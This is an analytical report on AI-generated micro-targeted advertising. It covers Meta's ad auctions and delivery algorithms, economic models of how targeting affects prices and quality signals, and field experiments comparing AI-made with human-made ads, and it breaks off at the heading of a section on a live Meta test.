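# AI-Generated Micro-Targeted Advertising: Harm to Consumers, and Whether Boycotts or Ad Blocking Can Counter It

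## What are AI-made micro-targeted ads, and what would count as harm?

AI-made micro-targeted advertising combines two practices. Advertisers use generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or video from a short instruction, to make the content of an ad. A platform such as Facebook or Instagram then uses data about small groups or individuals to choose who sees the ad, or which version each person sees. The second practice, called micro-targeting, is much older. Generative AI widened its scope, because a shop that once ran one picture and one slogan can now run fifty versions of an ad and let the platform match them to different viewers.

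Critics think AI-made micro-targeted ads leave consumers worse off, through bad purchases, wasted attention, trickery or loss of privacy. Defenders answer that people see ads for things they want, and that the ads pay for services they use free of charge. A consumer who sides with the critics can stop buying from firms that advertise this way or install an ad blocker. How well either works depends on the type of harm. Few studies test AI-made ad content, targeting and consumer welfare together, and most of the evidence covers only one of the three.

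### One ad from start to finish

In an invented example, a small firm sells a waterproof jacket for $90 and wants to reach buyers on Instagram, which Meta owns along with Facebook. The owner starts with the settings listed in *Bidding*, Meta's guide for developers: a goal (such as purchases), a budget, a bid strategy, the pace of spending, and the event that triggers a charge, which can be an impression (one showing of the ad), a click or some other action.

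The owner then uploads a photograph and a description, and an AI tool returns several variants of the ad with different backgrounds, headlines or wording. Meta's tools can also make still images from a video. In June 2026 the company was extending them to translate voiceovers into at least eleven languages, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

The ad then enters an auction, which runs each time a space for an ad comes up in front of a user. Meta weighs the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that this user will respond, and an assessment of the ad's quality, as El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, explain. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the rule as a formula:

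total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

Suppose the jacket firm bids $20 for a purchase and Meta's models estimate a 0.5% chance that this viewer buys. Multiplying the two gives 10 cents. A watch seller bids $40, but the estimate for the same viewer is 0.2%, which gives 8 cents. If each ad earns 2 cents for quality, the jacket wins by 12 cents to 10 with half the bid. Suppose the jacket firm then shows a viewer who cycles a variant of the ad with a cyclist in the rain. If the estimate rises to 0.7%, the total rises to 16 cents without a higher bid. Advertisers therefore have a commercial reason to make many variants, because a better predicted fit wins auctions that would otherwise cost more.

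Most advertisers never name a bid. Jon Loomer's Pubcast (2025), a podcast for people who run such campaigns, explains that Meta sets it for them, within any limits they choose. The podcast also says the formula includes other terms because, if money alone decided, rich advertisers with terrible ads would dominate and spoil the experience for users. The quality term therefore gives some weight to the viewer's interest, but it concerns the quality of the ad, not how well the jacket holds up in the rain.

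The jacket firm doesn't pick the individual people who see its ad. Thousands of these auctions determine the audience, and the system that runs them is called the delivery algorithm. In July 2026, Meta told investors that it had begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, instead of scoring every possible ad separately (Meta, 2026). It said the models use the content of ads and a person's preferences together to predict the best ad for that person. The inputs include how people interact with ordinary posts as well as ads.

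The models use data on clicks and purchases to improve their next predictions, and this data has also begun to shape new ads. The tool Meta was testing in June shows marketers which of their ads perform well and why, then helps generate new ones from that analysis, and the cycle repeats. Every round optimizes for the goal the advertiser chose at the start.

### Authorship, targeting and tailoring

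Public debate about "AI ads" often conflates three things that can each occur alone: AI authorship, targeting and tailoring. AI authorship means that a machine made the ad; a soft-drink company can show one AI-generated film to an entire country. Targeting means choosing the audience, and a firm can aim a single human-made poster at hikers. Tailoring means fitting the message to a person or group, which copywriters did by hand long before software could. Banning targeting would not resolve complaints about fake-looking pictures, which concern authorship, nor would banning AI pictures resolve complaints about profiling.

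One reason the line between targeting and tailoring has blurred on Meta's automated system is that the advertiser no longer controls the audience. El Fraihi and colleagues note that under the Advantage+ audience setting, Meta treats the ages, genders or interests an advertiser enters as suggestions. Meta shows the ad to people outside that group if its models predict they will respond, and people inside the group may not see it.

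The other reason is that an ad's content helps determine who sees it. The same team tested this with ads for a general-interest travel article. Language models wrote versions for men, women, young adults and older adults. The team restricted the audience only by location, to the United Kingdom, and ran 30 identical sets of each version for twelve hours. When the ad had a picture and no text, 62.7% of the people it reached were men. Adding text in a tone meant for women lowered that share to 54.4%. Text that stressed the parts of the article likely to appeal to 18-to-24-year-olds raised their share from 41% to 49%. Two of the three styles of tailoring for people over 55 backfired, cutting their share from 14% to about 8%.

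An advertiser who changes only an ad's text also changes who sees it, sometimes shifting delivery away from the intended audience. This makes most of the evidence from the platforms harder to interpret. Meta's own testing tool splits users into separate groups, one per variant, but the delivery algorithm still selects the users most likely to respond within each group. If one variant gets more clicks, the cause may be its wording or the people who saw it. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test of engagement, and decline to treat it as a measure of how persuasive the messages were.

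### How far this had gone by late 2026

Ads were being adjusted automatically for each viewer before the current wave of AI tools. Meta's *Introducing New Automation Tools to Increase Sales and Drive Growth* (2022) announced a feature that did this for small businesses. Use of generative features grew afterwards. In mid-2024, more than 1 million advertisers had used at least one of Meta's in the past month, according to AdExchanger. Meta's later count rose from 4 million to 8 million by the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, and in July the company put it at over 9 million small businesses. Use of image generation more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

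These counts don't show how much firms use the tools, because "at least one tool" covers both a firm that accepted a suggested headline once and a firm that generates everything. A firm may also use a tool without choosing to. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI confirmed that Meta had automatically enrolled it in a tool that alters images, after a distorted picture of a bicycle had run on Instagram for about a week without REI's knowledge, according to PPC Land.

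Ad spending is a second, slightly different measure. In the second quarter of 2026, advertisers were spending at a rate of over $75 billion a year through Advantage+, Meta's suite for automating campaigns from end to end, up from just over $60 billion in October 2025 (Meta, 2025). Meta's whole advertising business grew at about the same speed, so the suite's share of ad revenue stayed fairly steady. It was about 30% in the third quarter of 2025, based on the growth rates in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), and roughly 32% of the $59.4 billion Meta earned from advertising in the second quarter of 2026.

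That third also mostly measures automated targeting and budgeting. Meta's showcase customer, the Indian clothing brand Underneat, got 13% more purchases after automating its choice of audience, placement and budget. The account does not mention AI-made ad content.

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said advertisers would eventually just "tell us a business objective and a budget" and leave the rest to the company. In 2026 Meta said it would start doing part of this that summer, using product data (title, price, availability, description) to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, describes the advertiser's remaining job as supplying context and guidance. Google and Amazon also sell advertisers tools that generate images, text and video, so Meta is not alone in moving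 in this direction, although the figures above apply only to Meta.

### Four measures

Four measures come up often in this subject, two from the advertising industry and two from economics. The examples again use the $90 jacket.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | The share of showings that lead to a click | 1,000 showings and 20 clicks make 2% |
| Conversion rate | The share of people who go on to buy, out of those who saw the ad or those who clicked | 5 buyers are 0.5% of 1,000 viewers, or 25% of 20 clickers |
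| Consumer surplus | The most a buyer would have paid, minus the price | A buyer who would have paid $120 gains $30 |
| Willingness to accept | The smallest payment for which a person will give something up | A user who would quit Instagram for a month for $40, but not for $39, values that month at $40 |

The two meanings of conversion rate differ fifty-fold in this example, so a company's conversion figure is ambiguous unless the company says which meaning it used. People also usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so a study that measures willingness to accept will put a higher value on privacy, or on a free service, than one that measures willingness to pay.

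### The possible harms

"Harm" here covers at least five claims, and it is quite coherent to accept one and reject the others.

The simplest kind of harm is that people buy worse or more expensive products. An ad may lead someone to a $90 jacket when an equally good one costs $70 elsewhere, or a seller may use data to find people who will accept a high price. This claim is mainly about targeting. To test it, a researcher has to compare what people buy after seeing targeted ads with what similar people buy after seeing untargeted ads or none.

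Lost time and attention is an objection to all advertising, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The loss grows with ad load, the share of what a user sees that is advertising, and can be priced using willingness to accept. Meta served 14% more ad impressions in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which it attributed to growth in users and engagement and to "ad load optimizations".

Deception requires a false belief about the product, who is speaking, or whether something is an ad at all, which can be unclear when ads appear inside a chatbot's answers. AI authorship matters most for this kind of harm because an image generator can show a product in a form that nobody sells. REI's bicycle is a mild case, and it shows that an ad can deceive even when nobody at the retailer meant to mislead anyone. The test is to ask viewers what they believe after seeing the ad and compare their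 answers with the facts.

An ad can exploit a person's weakness even if every word of it is true. For example, a betting company's offer might reach a man who is trying to stop gambling, at the hour when he usually gives in. This can happen without anyone planning it. If people in his position click more than others do, a system that ranks ads by predicted response will show them more such offers. Establishing this harm would require evidence that vulnerable people receive more of these ads than other people and buy things they later regret.

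Loss of privacy can also count as harm. Some people object to a company keeping a detailed profile of them even if nothing further comes of it, so for them the harm occurs before any ad appears. Willingness to accept can capture this objection. Others mind only the consequences, such as a leak or a higher price, and assessing that harm requires evidence of leaks and higher prices.

### The possible benefits

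There are also four benefits to weigh against these harms, and they need testing just as much. An ad can tell people about a useful product they did not know existed, in which case the whole surplus on the purchase is a gain. It can also save them search time, such as the forty minutes a cyclist would have spent comparing jackets. Both benefits come from targeting, because they depend on match quality, meaning how well the ads fit the person's interests.

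Advertising also pays for services. It supplied $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so it almost entirely funds apps that 3.6 billion people open every day. This is a strong argument for advertising but a weaker one for micro-targeting, because micro-targeting contributes only the revenue beyond what untargeted ads would bring in.

Lastly, cheaper ad production may let more small sellers advertise, including firms that could never have hired an agency. Consumers gain if this brings more variety or lower prices. Nine million small businesses use the tools, which is consistent with such a gain but also with the same firms all bidding against one another for the same viewers.

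### Why clicks and sales do not settle the matter

Suppose three people click on the jacket ad and each pay $90. Anna would otherwise have bought nothing, and the jacket is worth $120 to her, so she is $30 better off. Ben would have found an equally good jacket for $70, so the ad cost him $20. Carla, influenced by the ad, would have valued the jacket at $120 when she bought it, but after wearing it for a month she would value it at $60, so she is $30 worse off. Meta's records show three clicks, three conversions and $270 in sales, but the buyers together lost $20. The records would be the same if all three buyers had been like Anna and gained a total of $90.

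Carla's case is also hard for economists to assess. They calculate consumer surplus from the buyer's own valuation of a product, and persuasive advertising works partly by changing that valuation. It therefore matters a good deal whether a study asks people what the product is worth to them at the checkout or some weeks later.

Better commercial measurement does not solve this problem, because it shows what ads are worth to sellers. Meta's headline figure for 2026 is that a dollar of advertising brings the advertiser $4.13 in sales on average, 25% more than in 2022. The underlying study covered more than a million campaigns and used randomised experiments to estimate the sales the ads caused, which is far better than counting clicks. But Anna's purchase and Ben's both count as sales the ad caused. The same limitation applies to the 15.7% rise in Facebook conversions that Meta attributed to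 its newer models, and to the average price of an ad, which EconoTimes reports was up 14% in the third quarter.

They also leave out nearly everyone who sees an ad. Of the 1,000 people who saw the jacket, 995 did not buy it. If each of them looked at it for two seconds, together they spent about 33 minutes on an ad that produced five sales. Meta also used data about all 995 to decide to show it to them.

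## What changes when a tailored ad costs almost nothing to make?

A firm that sells to several kinds of people has to decide how many of them deserve an ad of their own. Suppose the jacket firm earns a margin of $20 on each sale. Write m for that margin, c for the cost of making one more variant, and Δ for the rise in the conversion rate (here the share of people shown the ad who buy) when a group sees the variant instead of the general ad. Showing the variant to n people brings n × Δ extra sales, worth n × m × Δ. The smallest audience worth a variant of its own is the one at which this sum equals c:

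n* = c / (m × Δ)

Suppose a firm earns $20 per sale, and tailoring an ad to cyclists raises the share who buy from 0.5% to 0.6%. Each cyclist who sees the tailored ad is then worth an extra 2 cents on average. If a photographer and a copywriter charge $500 to make the ad, the firm needs to show it to 25,000 cyclists to break even. If an AI tool brings the cost down to $1, the firm needs only 50. In a market of a million people, the maximum number of groups it could tailor ads to without losing money rises from 40 to 20,000.

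Most of that dollar would be the owner's time. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Meta's Text Generation tool, which still leaves the advertiser to pick which variations to run. Two minutes spent reading them at $30 an hour comes to $1. A firm that skips the reading can spend even less, but risks running something like REI's distorted bicycle.

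If Δ is zero, no variant pays, however cheap it is. Δ also tends to shrink as groups get smaller, because a variant for cyclists who commute has to beat the existing cyclist variant, which already fits them fairly well. And a firm cannot measure Δ in a tiny group. Distinguishing a 0.6% purchase rate from a 0.5% one with the usual statistical confidence takes roughly 86,000 viewers for each ad, while an audience of 50 produces on average a third of one sale. The firm has to rely on the delivery algorithm's predictions instead.

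*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes the same bottleneck. Generative models have made candidate ads much cheaper, but live tests are noisy and can include only a limited number. Its main experiment tested 50 ads, and AI had refined all six of the best performers. With this approach, a firm produces many cheap drafts and keeps the best without profiling anyone. Firms would therefore keep some of the commercial gain from generative AI even if micro-targeting were completely banned.

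### Who keeps the gain

Suppose a click is worth $1.00 to the jacket firm and $0.90 to a watch seller, and the platform sells it in a second-price auction. The highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid, so the jacket firm pays $0.90 and keeps $0.10. If both firms adopt AI-made variants and clicks become 10% more valuable to each, the click is worth $1.10 to the jacket firm and $0.99 to the watch seller. The jacket firm then pays $0.99 and keeps $0.11, so the platform collects 9 of the 10 cents in added value.

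If only the jacket firm had adopted the tools, it would have kept $0.20. If only the watch seller had adopted them, the jacket firm would still have won but gained just one cent. Each firm therefore has a reason to adopt early, and a stronger reason not to go without the tools once its rivals have them, even though advertisers end up only slightly better off when all of them adopt.

Real auctions are more complicated. Amazon, for instance, adjusts bids for an ad's relevance before it applies a version of the second-price rule (Zhao and Berman, 2025, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*). The assumption of an even 10% rise also favors the platform. If an ad variant for cyclists makes the click worth $1.20 to the jacket firm but does nothing for the watch seller, the jacket firm keeps all of the increase. The 14% rise in Meta's average ad price is consistent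 with rivals improving together, though stronger demand for ads would also raise the price.

The person who clicks gets none of this money and gains only if the ad leads to a better product or a lower price.

### Does cheap creative destroy a signal of quality?

An ad that contains no facts may still help a buyer find a good product. In 1974 the economist Phillip Nelson argued that, for goods that people can judge only by using them, heavy advertising is itself evidence of quality. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts built a formal model of the idea in 1986.

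Suppose satisfied jacket buyers come back for two more items. A maker of good jackets then earns $60 on each customer it wins, while a maker of leaky ones earns $20 and never sees the customer again. If a launch campaign costs $40 per customer, the good maker profits from it and the bad one loses money. Buyers who see the campaign can therefore infer that the jacket is good, even if the ad shows only a celebrity on a mountain. At $10 per customer, both makers would advertise, and buyers could no longer infer quality from the campaign. This theory has never covered all advertising. A firm can also signal quality with its introductory price, and in Milgrom and Roberts's model a good firm spends money on ads to signal quality only if good products cost more to make than bad ones.

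Generative AI lowers one part of a campaign's cost. In MediaCat's *The semiotics of AI slop*, the consumer psychologist Eaon Pritchard argues that viewers judge a brand by the effort they can see. His main impression of a British seat-belt campaign with an AI-style picture of three teenagers was that the organisation couldn't be bothered. He thinks targeting had already done similar damage, because an ad that follows a person around lacks the credibility it would get from appearing in a respected publication. The article is an opinion piece and has no data on how other viewers react.

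A signal separates good senders from bad ones when it costs the bad ones more, so an equal saving for everyone would not break it. In the general model of *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), which does not concern ads, weak senders save more from AI and adopt it while strong senders still work by hand. The cost gap then narrows, and both may produce work of the same quality. To stand out, a strong sender has to spend more and reach a quality at which the gap is wide again. Something similar is plausible in advertising, where a firm with its own studio saves less than a firm without one. But the firm without a studio may as easily be an honest newcomer as a seller of bad products, so polished ads were never a reliable sign of product quality.

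Buyers may also be slow to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of personal messages, finds that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their writing, even though generative AI is widely used. If buyers treat ads the same way, they will keep trusting polished ads after polish has stopped being evidence of anything, which is worse for them than if everyone ignored polish.

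However, the jacket firm still has to pay for every showing. In Nelson's argument, it doesn't matter whether the money goes to a film crew or to the owner of the ad space. A field experiment supports this reply. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, randomised about 200,000 users of the restaurant app Zomato in 13 Asian cities. Some saw advertisers' listings labelled as ads, and others saw the same listings in the same positions without the label. The label raised calls to the restaurants by 77%. The effect was larger for restaurants with few ratings, as the theory predicts, since diners know least about them. Users who saw the label also shifted towards restaurants with better ratings.

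The experiment measured calls to restaurants, not meals bought, and it predates generative AI. But the label disclosed only that a restaurant had paid, not how much, which is evidence against the view that an ad must look expensive to signal quality. Diners were also right to respond to the label, because the restaurants that advertised had better ratings to begin with and tended to earn higher ones over the next two years than those that did not. If cheap ad production brings worse sellers into the auctions, the label will be a weaker sign of quality. Micro-targeting also weakens the signal by hiding how much a firm spends. At an assumed $10 per thousand showings, the firm spends 50 cents to show a variant to 50 people. It may spend a large total on thousands of variants, but no single viewer can see that.

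### Targeting and the price of the product

In economists' models, the effect of targeting on prices depends on what the ads contain and who else sees them. AI matters in these models only where it changes a cost.

Cheap tailored ads could help consumers by giving them better information. Bird and Neeman's *The Effect of Privacy on Market Structure and Prices* summarises two models that support this view. In Robert and Stahl's 1993 model, firms sell identical goods and advertise their prices, which become competitive as the cost of advertising falls towards zero. In De Cornière's 2016 model, advertisers target people by what they search for, so buyers find more suitable products with less searching, and firms compete harder on price.

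Bird and Neeman's own model shows how this can fail. In the model, buyers can search for sellers, or sellers can reach interested buyers with ads. If firms quote one price in ads and another to people who search, ads can only help buyers, because search prices stay the same and ads add another option. If firms charge everyone the same price, buyers lose when the advertising market is large and uncompetitive, meaning that many people see a relevant ad but few also see a rival's. Firms can easily overcharge someone who has only one offer, and under a common price the people who search pay more too. In that case, cheap ad variants could help or hurt buyers, because they help more ads reach interested people but also help more rivals reach the same person.

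The model also implies that each buyer does better by sharing data and receiving targeted offers, even when buyers as a group would be better off without targeted ads. A person who opts out alone loses the offers and does not change the price.

Personal discounts can also push up list prices. *Price Discrimination in the Information Age* (Anderson, Baik and Larson, 2022) models firms that publish list prices and can then pay a fixed cost per person to send tailored discounts. A firm that raises its list price normally loses its least attached customers, but discounts let it win some of them back individually, so the increase is less risky. Whether list prices rise or fall depends on how many people prefer a brand to the next best by $10, $20 or $50. List prices rise if that number drops steeply at first and then tails off, leaving a core of devoted buyers (a convex curve), and fall if the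 curve is concave. Anderson and colleagues consider the convex case the more realistic one. In that case, targeting leaves buyers worse off than a ban on it would, as long as targeting is not too cheap.

AI affects that proviso because it makes working out a personal offer cheaper, and the fixed cost includes this as well as delivering the offer. As the cost falls, firms can afford to compete for more customers with discounts, so buyers in the model no longer necessarily lose, though they don't necessarily gain either. Refusing targeting has a better effect here than in Bird and Neeman's model because, under the same realistic conditions, people who opt out make firms compete harder on list prices, which benefits everybody.

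A platform that holds the data can also cause prices to rise elsewhere. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024) models a platform that knows what each user would pay and lets the winning advertiser make a personal offer. Suppose the jacket costs $90 on the firm's own website and an Instagram user would pay $110. The firm can't charge that user more than $90, because the user can check the website. If it raises the website price to $100, it loses a few loyal customers there but can charge up to $100 on Instagram. Firms in the model raise their website prices for this reason. People on the platform get better matches, and those with less to spend get discounts they would otherwise miss, but people who buy elsewhere pay more.

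The increase is larger, and consumer surplus smaller, when the platform runs the whole campaign for a fixed budget than when advertisers bid in an auction. Bergemann and colleagues cite estimates that such managed campaigns already produce over 80% of digital advertising. Meta's Advantage+ is similar in that it takes a budget and a goal. But the model also assumes a monopoly platform that sets personal prices, and an ad that changes only the picture behind a $90 jacket does not personalize the price.

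The last route from ads to prices is cost. If AI-made variants lift the price of a click, as in the auction above, sellers may pass the increase on. Britain's competition regulator, which Bergemann and colleagues quote, expects them to do so even where sellers compete fiercely. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, published a counterexample in 2022. Suppose a firm's profit is

N × (p − k) × d(p) − cost of reaching N people

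where N is the audience, p the price, k the cost of making one unit and d(p) the share of the audience who buy at that price. Dearer ads lead the firm to reach fewer people, but the best price depends only on (p − k) × d(p), so it stays the same. The crux is how ad costs behave. If they grow with every unit sold, as a sales commission does, they belong in k, and the price goes up.

Zhao and Berman's model supports the regulator's view when sellers compete in the ordinary way: the harder it is for shoppers to look past the top results, the more sellers bid for the top slot, and the more they charge. But in simulations where searching was hard and learning algorithms set both bids and prices, the algorithms learned to bid low, since ads are an expense both sellers would like to avoid, and prices ended up below the competitive level. Buyers would then gain because sellers competed less for ads.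 Data on about 2 million Amazon products are consistent with the simulations, although the comparison is not an experiment.

### Experiments on a large retail platform

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised field experiments that measured how generative AI affected sales on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform kept prices the same for people with and without the AI version. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform at the time, and a third worked there.

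Five of the experiments have detailed sales data. The conversion rate here is the share of people in the test who bought anything, except for Google ad titles, where it is the share of advertised products that sold at least once.

| Use of generative AI | Compared with | Change in sales | Change in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% | +21.7% |
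| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Push messages to phones | Messages written by staff | +1.6% (not significant) | +3.0% |
| Titles of Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) | −2.3% (not significant) |

The chatbot's 16.3% sales increase depends heavily on what it was compared with, since the same chatbot made no significant difference to sales when compared with human agents. The other two experiments, on payment disputes and on translating customer-service chats, have no sales figures.

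Only the last two rows concern advertising, and neither shows a clear rise in sales. The ad titles came from a model that had not been trained to write them. It rewrote a sunglasses title that began "2024 New Arrival" as a tidier description, dropping words that attract shoppers. Ads with AI titles got fewer views and clicks.

The push messages are the closest thing in these experiments to AI-made micro-targeting. Staff had written about 2,000 messages for some 6.9 million people in the comparison group, or one for every 3,400. AI produced nearly 2.7 million variants for the treatment group, but only about 40% of that group received them, or roughly one variant per recipient. The resulting rise in conversion was real but tiny. If the platform chose the recipients at random, the rise was about 0.012 percentage points per recipient, an eighth of the Δ in the jacket example. If the platform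 keeps $3 from each extra buyer, then by the formula a message for one person is profitable only if it costs less than 0.04 cents, which is too little to pay a copywriter. The platform also sends push messages without bidding in an auction or paying for space, so the costly-signal defence of advertising doesn't apply to them.

Fang and colleagues see useful but imperfect evidence that the extra sales did not come from misleading consumers. More people bought, buyers spent about the same as before, and ratings did not get worse. The return rate on orders in the push-message test fell by 11.4%. Because the researchers followed returns for a year, their data would include some buyers like Carla, who regretted the jacket after a month, but many people don't bother to send a parcel back across a border. Neither returns nor ratings would show the harm to Ben, who likes his jacket and doesn't know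 he overpaid.

Newer and less active shoppers responded more strongly. Fang and colleagues suggest that these shoppers have more trouble finding and judging products, so better information helps them more. Inexperienced shoppers may also be easier to persuade, and the experiments cannot separate these two explanations. The experiments also cannot test the price models, because prices did not change, or show what happens once every competitor has the same tools.

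### Do small sellers get in?

The break-even formula shows why small firms in particular would welcome cheap ad production. A shop with 2,000 possible customers, the same $20 margin and the same Δ earns at most $40 from a tailored ad, so it would never commission one at $500 but can afford several at $1 each.

Once the shop has an ad, it still has to win auctions to show it. If it values a click at $0.95 in the earlier example, it loses to the jacket firm and only raises the price that firm pays from $0.90 to $0.95. If its product suits the viewer so well that a click is worth $1.20, it wins, pays $1.00, and the viewer sees a seller who would otherwise have been absent. Buyers gain from entry mostly through newcomers whose products suit them this well. In the longer run, buyers could also gain on price. Bird and Neeman cite a 2022 model by Rhodes and Zhou in which personalised pricing can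 hurt buyers when the number of firms is fixed, but always benefits them when firms are free to enter.

There is little evidence on actual sellers. In the three experiments where Fang and colleagues could compare sellers, smaller and newer ones often seemed to gain more from generative AI, but most of the differences were too imprecise to distinguish from chance. All of these sellers were already on the platform, so the comparison does not measure whether AI helps new firms enter the market. Sahni and Nair found that newer restaurants were more likely to advertise on Zomato, which suggests that paid placement is useful to little-known firms. But the restaurants that advertised were also more popular and more expensive, and none of them had AI to make their ads. Pritchard expects the lower barrier to let in poor products and deceptive sellers too.

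## Do ads tailored by AI persuade people better?

Using the break-even formula requires a value for Δ, and the jacket example assumed that an ad made for cyclists raises the share who buy from 0.5% to 0.6%. Researchers have tried to measure such gains, but their experiments often change both who makes the ad and whether it is tailored. Suppose the jacket firm replaces a photographer's general ad with an AI-made ad for cyclists and gets more clicks. AI may have made a better picture, or cyclists may have liked seeing a cyclist. To separate the two explanations, the firm would have to compare the cyclist ad with a general ad also made by AI. The difference matters to consumers because a firm can make a better picture without using data about anyone.

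### AI-made ads against human-made ads

Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and two colleagues ran shampoo ads on the Google Display Network, which places banners on millions of websites and apps. They compared an ad made by human experts, versions of it that AI had altered by changing details such as the background or face, and ads that AI made from scratch. The ads made from scratch had a click-through rate up to 19% higher than the human ad, according to *The AI Advertising Paradox*, a summary from NYU Stern, where Ghose teaches. The altered ads did no better than the original. Dataiads, a marketing vendor, gives the underlying rates as 3.73% for the human ad and 4.44% for the ads made from scratch, or about seven more clicks per thousand showings.

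The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports the researchers' explanation that an AI model editing a finished ad has to work around someone else's design, and viewers find the result less realistic. A model starting from nothing can choose the composition, color and perspective together, and viewers take in the resulting image at a glance and respond to it with more emotion. The ads did best when AI had also designed the shampoo's packaging. That's useful to a company that will sell the shampoo in that packaging, but an ad for an existing product would show a bottle that isn't sold.

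The advantage reversed when ads were labelled as AI-made, with the labelled ads getting about 31.5% fewer clicks than the unlabelled human ads. If these were the same ads that had been 19% ahead, the label reduced their clicks by about 42% (from 119 to 68.5, counting the human ad as 100). The label didn't change the picture, so the drop measures how viewers feel about AI and is little evidence of how well AI designs ads.

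*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-made and human-made ad images across 202 advertisers on Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. It used 4,633 ads from the summer of 2023, in sets where one advertiser had launched both kinds of image for the same product on the same day. In the raw totals, AI images had a higher click-through rate, 0.76% against 0.65%. Within the matched sets there was no significant difference, so the raw gap probably had more to do with which campaigns used AI than with the images themselves. AI images that didn't look AI-made did beat human-made ones. Smaller and less experienced advertisers also gained relatively more from AI images, which fits the idea that cheap ad production helps small sellers most.

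A system that Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built for an outdoor-activities company produced a larger gain. AI generated background images, marketers checked that they suited the brand, and the system learned from live tests which ones people clicked. On Instagram, its images had a click-through rate of 0.98%, about 50% higher than the 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026). Another AI system that optimized only for looks reached 0.78%, so much of the lead came from learning what people click. Eighteen months later, without retraining, the system's lead over the company's current human-made campaign was down to 4% (3.38% against 3.24%). Both rates were several times higher than in the first test because the second ran in the booking season, so the timing of an ad can evidently affect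 clicks far more than who made it.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 Americans two ads for an invented phone, one made by people and one by AI, and asked which they preferred. Participants didn't know which was which, and both ads in a pair used the same principle of persuasion. Overall, 59.1% chose the AI ad. Its lead was widest for appeals to authority (63.0%) and popularity (62.5%), and narrower for rational argument (59.5%). It had almost no lead for limited-time offers (51.5%), which people distrusted whoever had made them. However, the study tested only four pairs of ads, one for each principle, so it provides rather little evidence about AI-made ads in general.

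AI-made ads therefore seem to attract clicks at least as well as human-made ones, and sometimes clearly better. One exception is the AI-written Google ad titles that Fang and colleagues tested, which got fewer clicks than the sellers' own titles.

### Matching ads to personality

In an earlier experiment with 400 people, Meguellati and colleagues compared tailored ads written by humans and by AI. They took human-written one-line ads for the same phone, aimed at people high in openness (curiosity about new things) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry), and had a language model write equivalents. When participants saw all four ads together, 51.1% chose one of the AI's and 48.9% chose one of the human writers', so the two did about equally well. The main finding is that AI can replace a copywriter at this task. The experiment included no general ad, so it didn't test whether tailoring makes ads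 more persuasive.

One comparison seems to test whether tailored ads persuade better, but it compares two kinds of people looking at the same ad. People high in openness said they were more likely to buy after seeing the AI's openness ad than other people did (4.14 against 3.69 on a five-point scale). People high in openness may simply be keener on any new phone. The results for the neuroticism ads also give no sign that matching helps, since anxious participants rated those ads slightly lower than everyone else did, although the differences could be due to chance. A proper test would randomly show people with the same trait either a matched ad or a general one.

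### Personalised videos on WhatsApp

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, did include a general ad. They worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products to send WhatsApp messages to 21,328 existing customers, split at random into three groups. The first group received AI-generated videos in which a digital double of the brand's ambassador greeted them by name and spoke about something related to their past purchases. For example, a customer who had bought dishwashing liquid heard about a new range of cleaning sheets. The second group received personalised pictures with text, the usual format for such messages. The third group all received the same general video.

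The personalised videos' click-through rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than that of the personalised pictures and 6.5 points higher than that of the general video, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?*. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* reports these gains as "9.4% higher" and "6.5% higher", which would be a much smaller effect. If the general video's rate were 10%, for example, a gain of 6.5 percentage points would raise it to 16.5%, while a relative gain of 6.5% would raise it to 10.65%. Kapoor and Kumar's published abstract confirms that the figures are percentage points. The MIT brief doesn't give the groups' actual click-through rates, so the relative gains can't be calculated from it.

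Only the 6.5-point difference measures the effect of tailoring. The 9.4-point difference is between two personalised ads, so it measures the advantage of video over pictures. Subtracting the first from the second implies that the general video, which used no personal data, beat the personalised pictures by about 2.9 points.

The 6.5-point difference is still the strongest result in favor of tailoring, and the random split makes it fairly trustworthy. But each customer got only one message, and the novelty of a familiar face saying one's name may wear off, as Kapoor and Kumar acknowledge. The retailer's marketing staff also controlled what the messages said, while AI supplied the face and voice and made it affordable to record thousands of versions. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well AI decides what to say to whom.

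More clicks don't guarantee a profit either. The researchers estimate that 10,000 such videos would cost about $13 each, nearly all of which would go to a one-time payment to a celebrity, and that further videos would cost about $1 each. In the jacket example, a quarter of the people who click buy, and each sale earns $20. If the same figures applied here, 100 more videos would cost $100 and bring 6.5 more clicks, 1.6 more sales and about $32 in margin.

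### A live test on Meta

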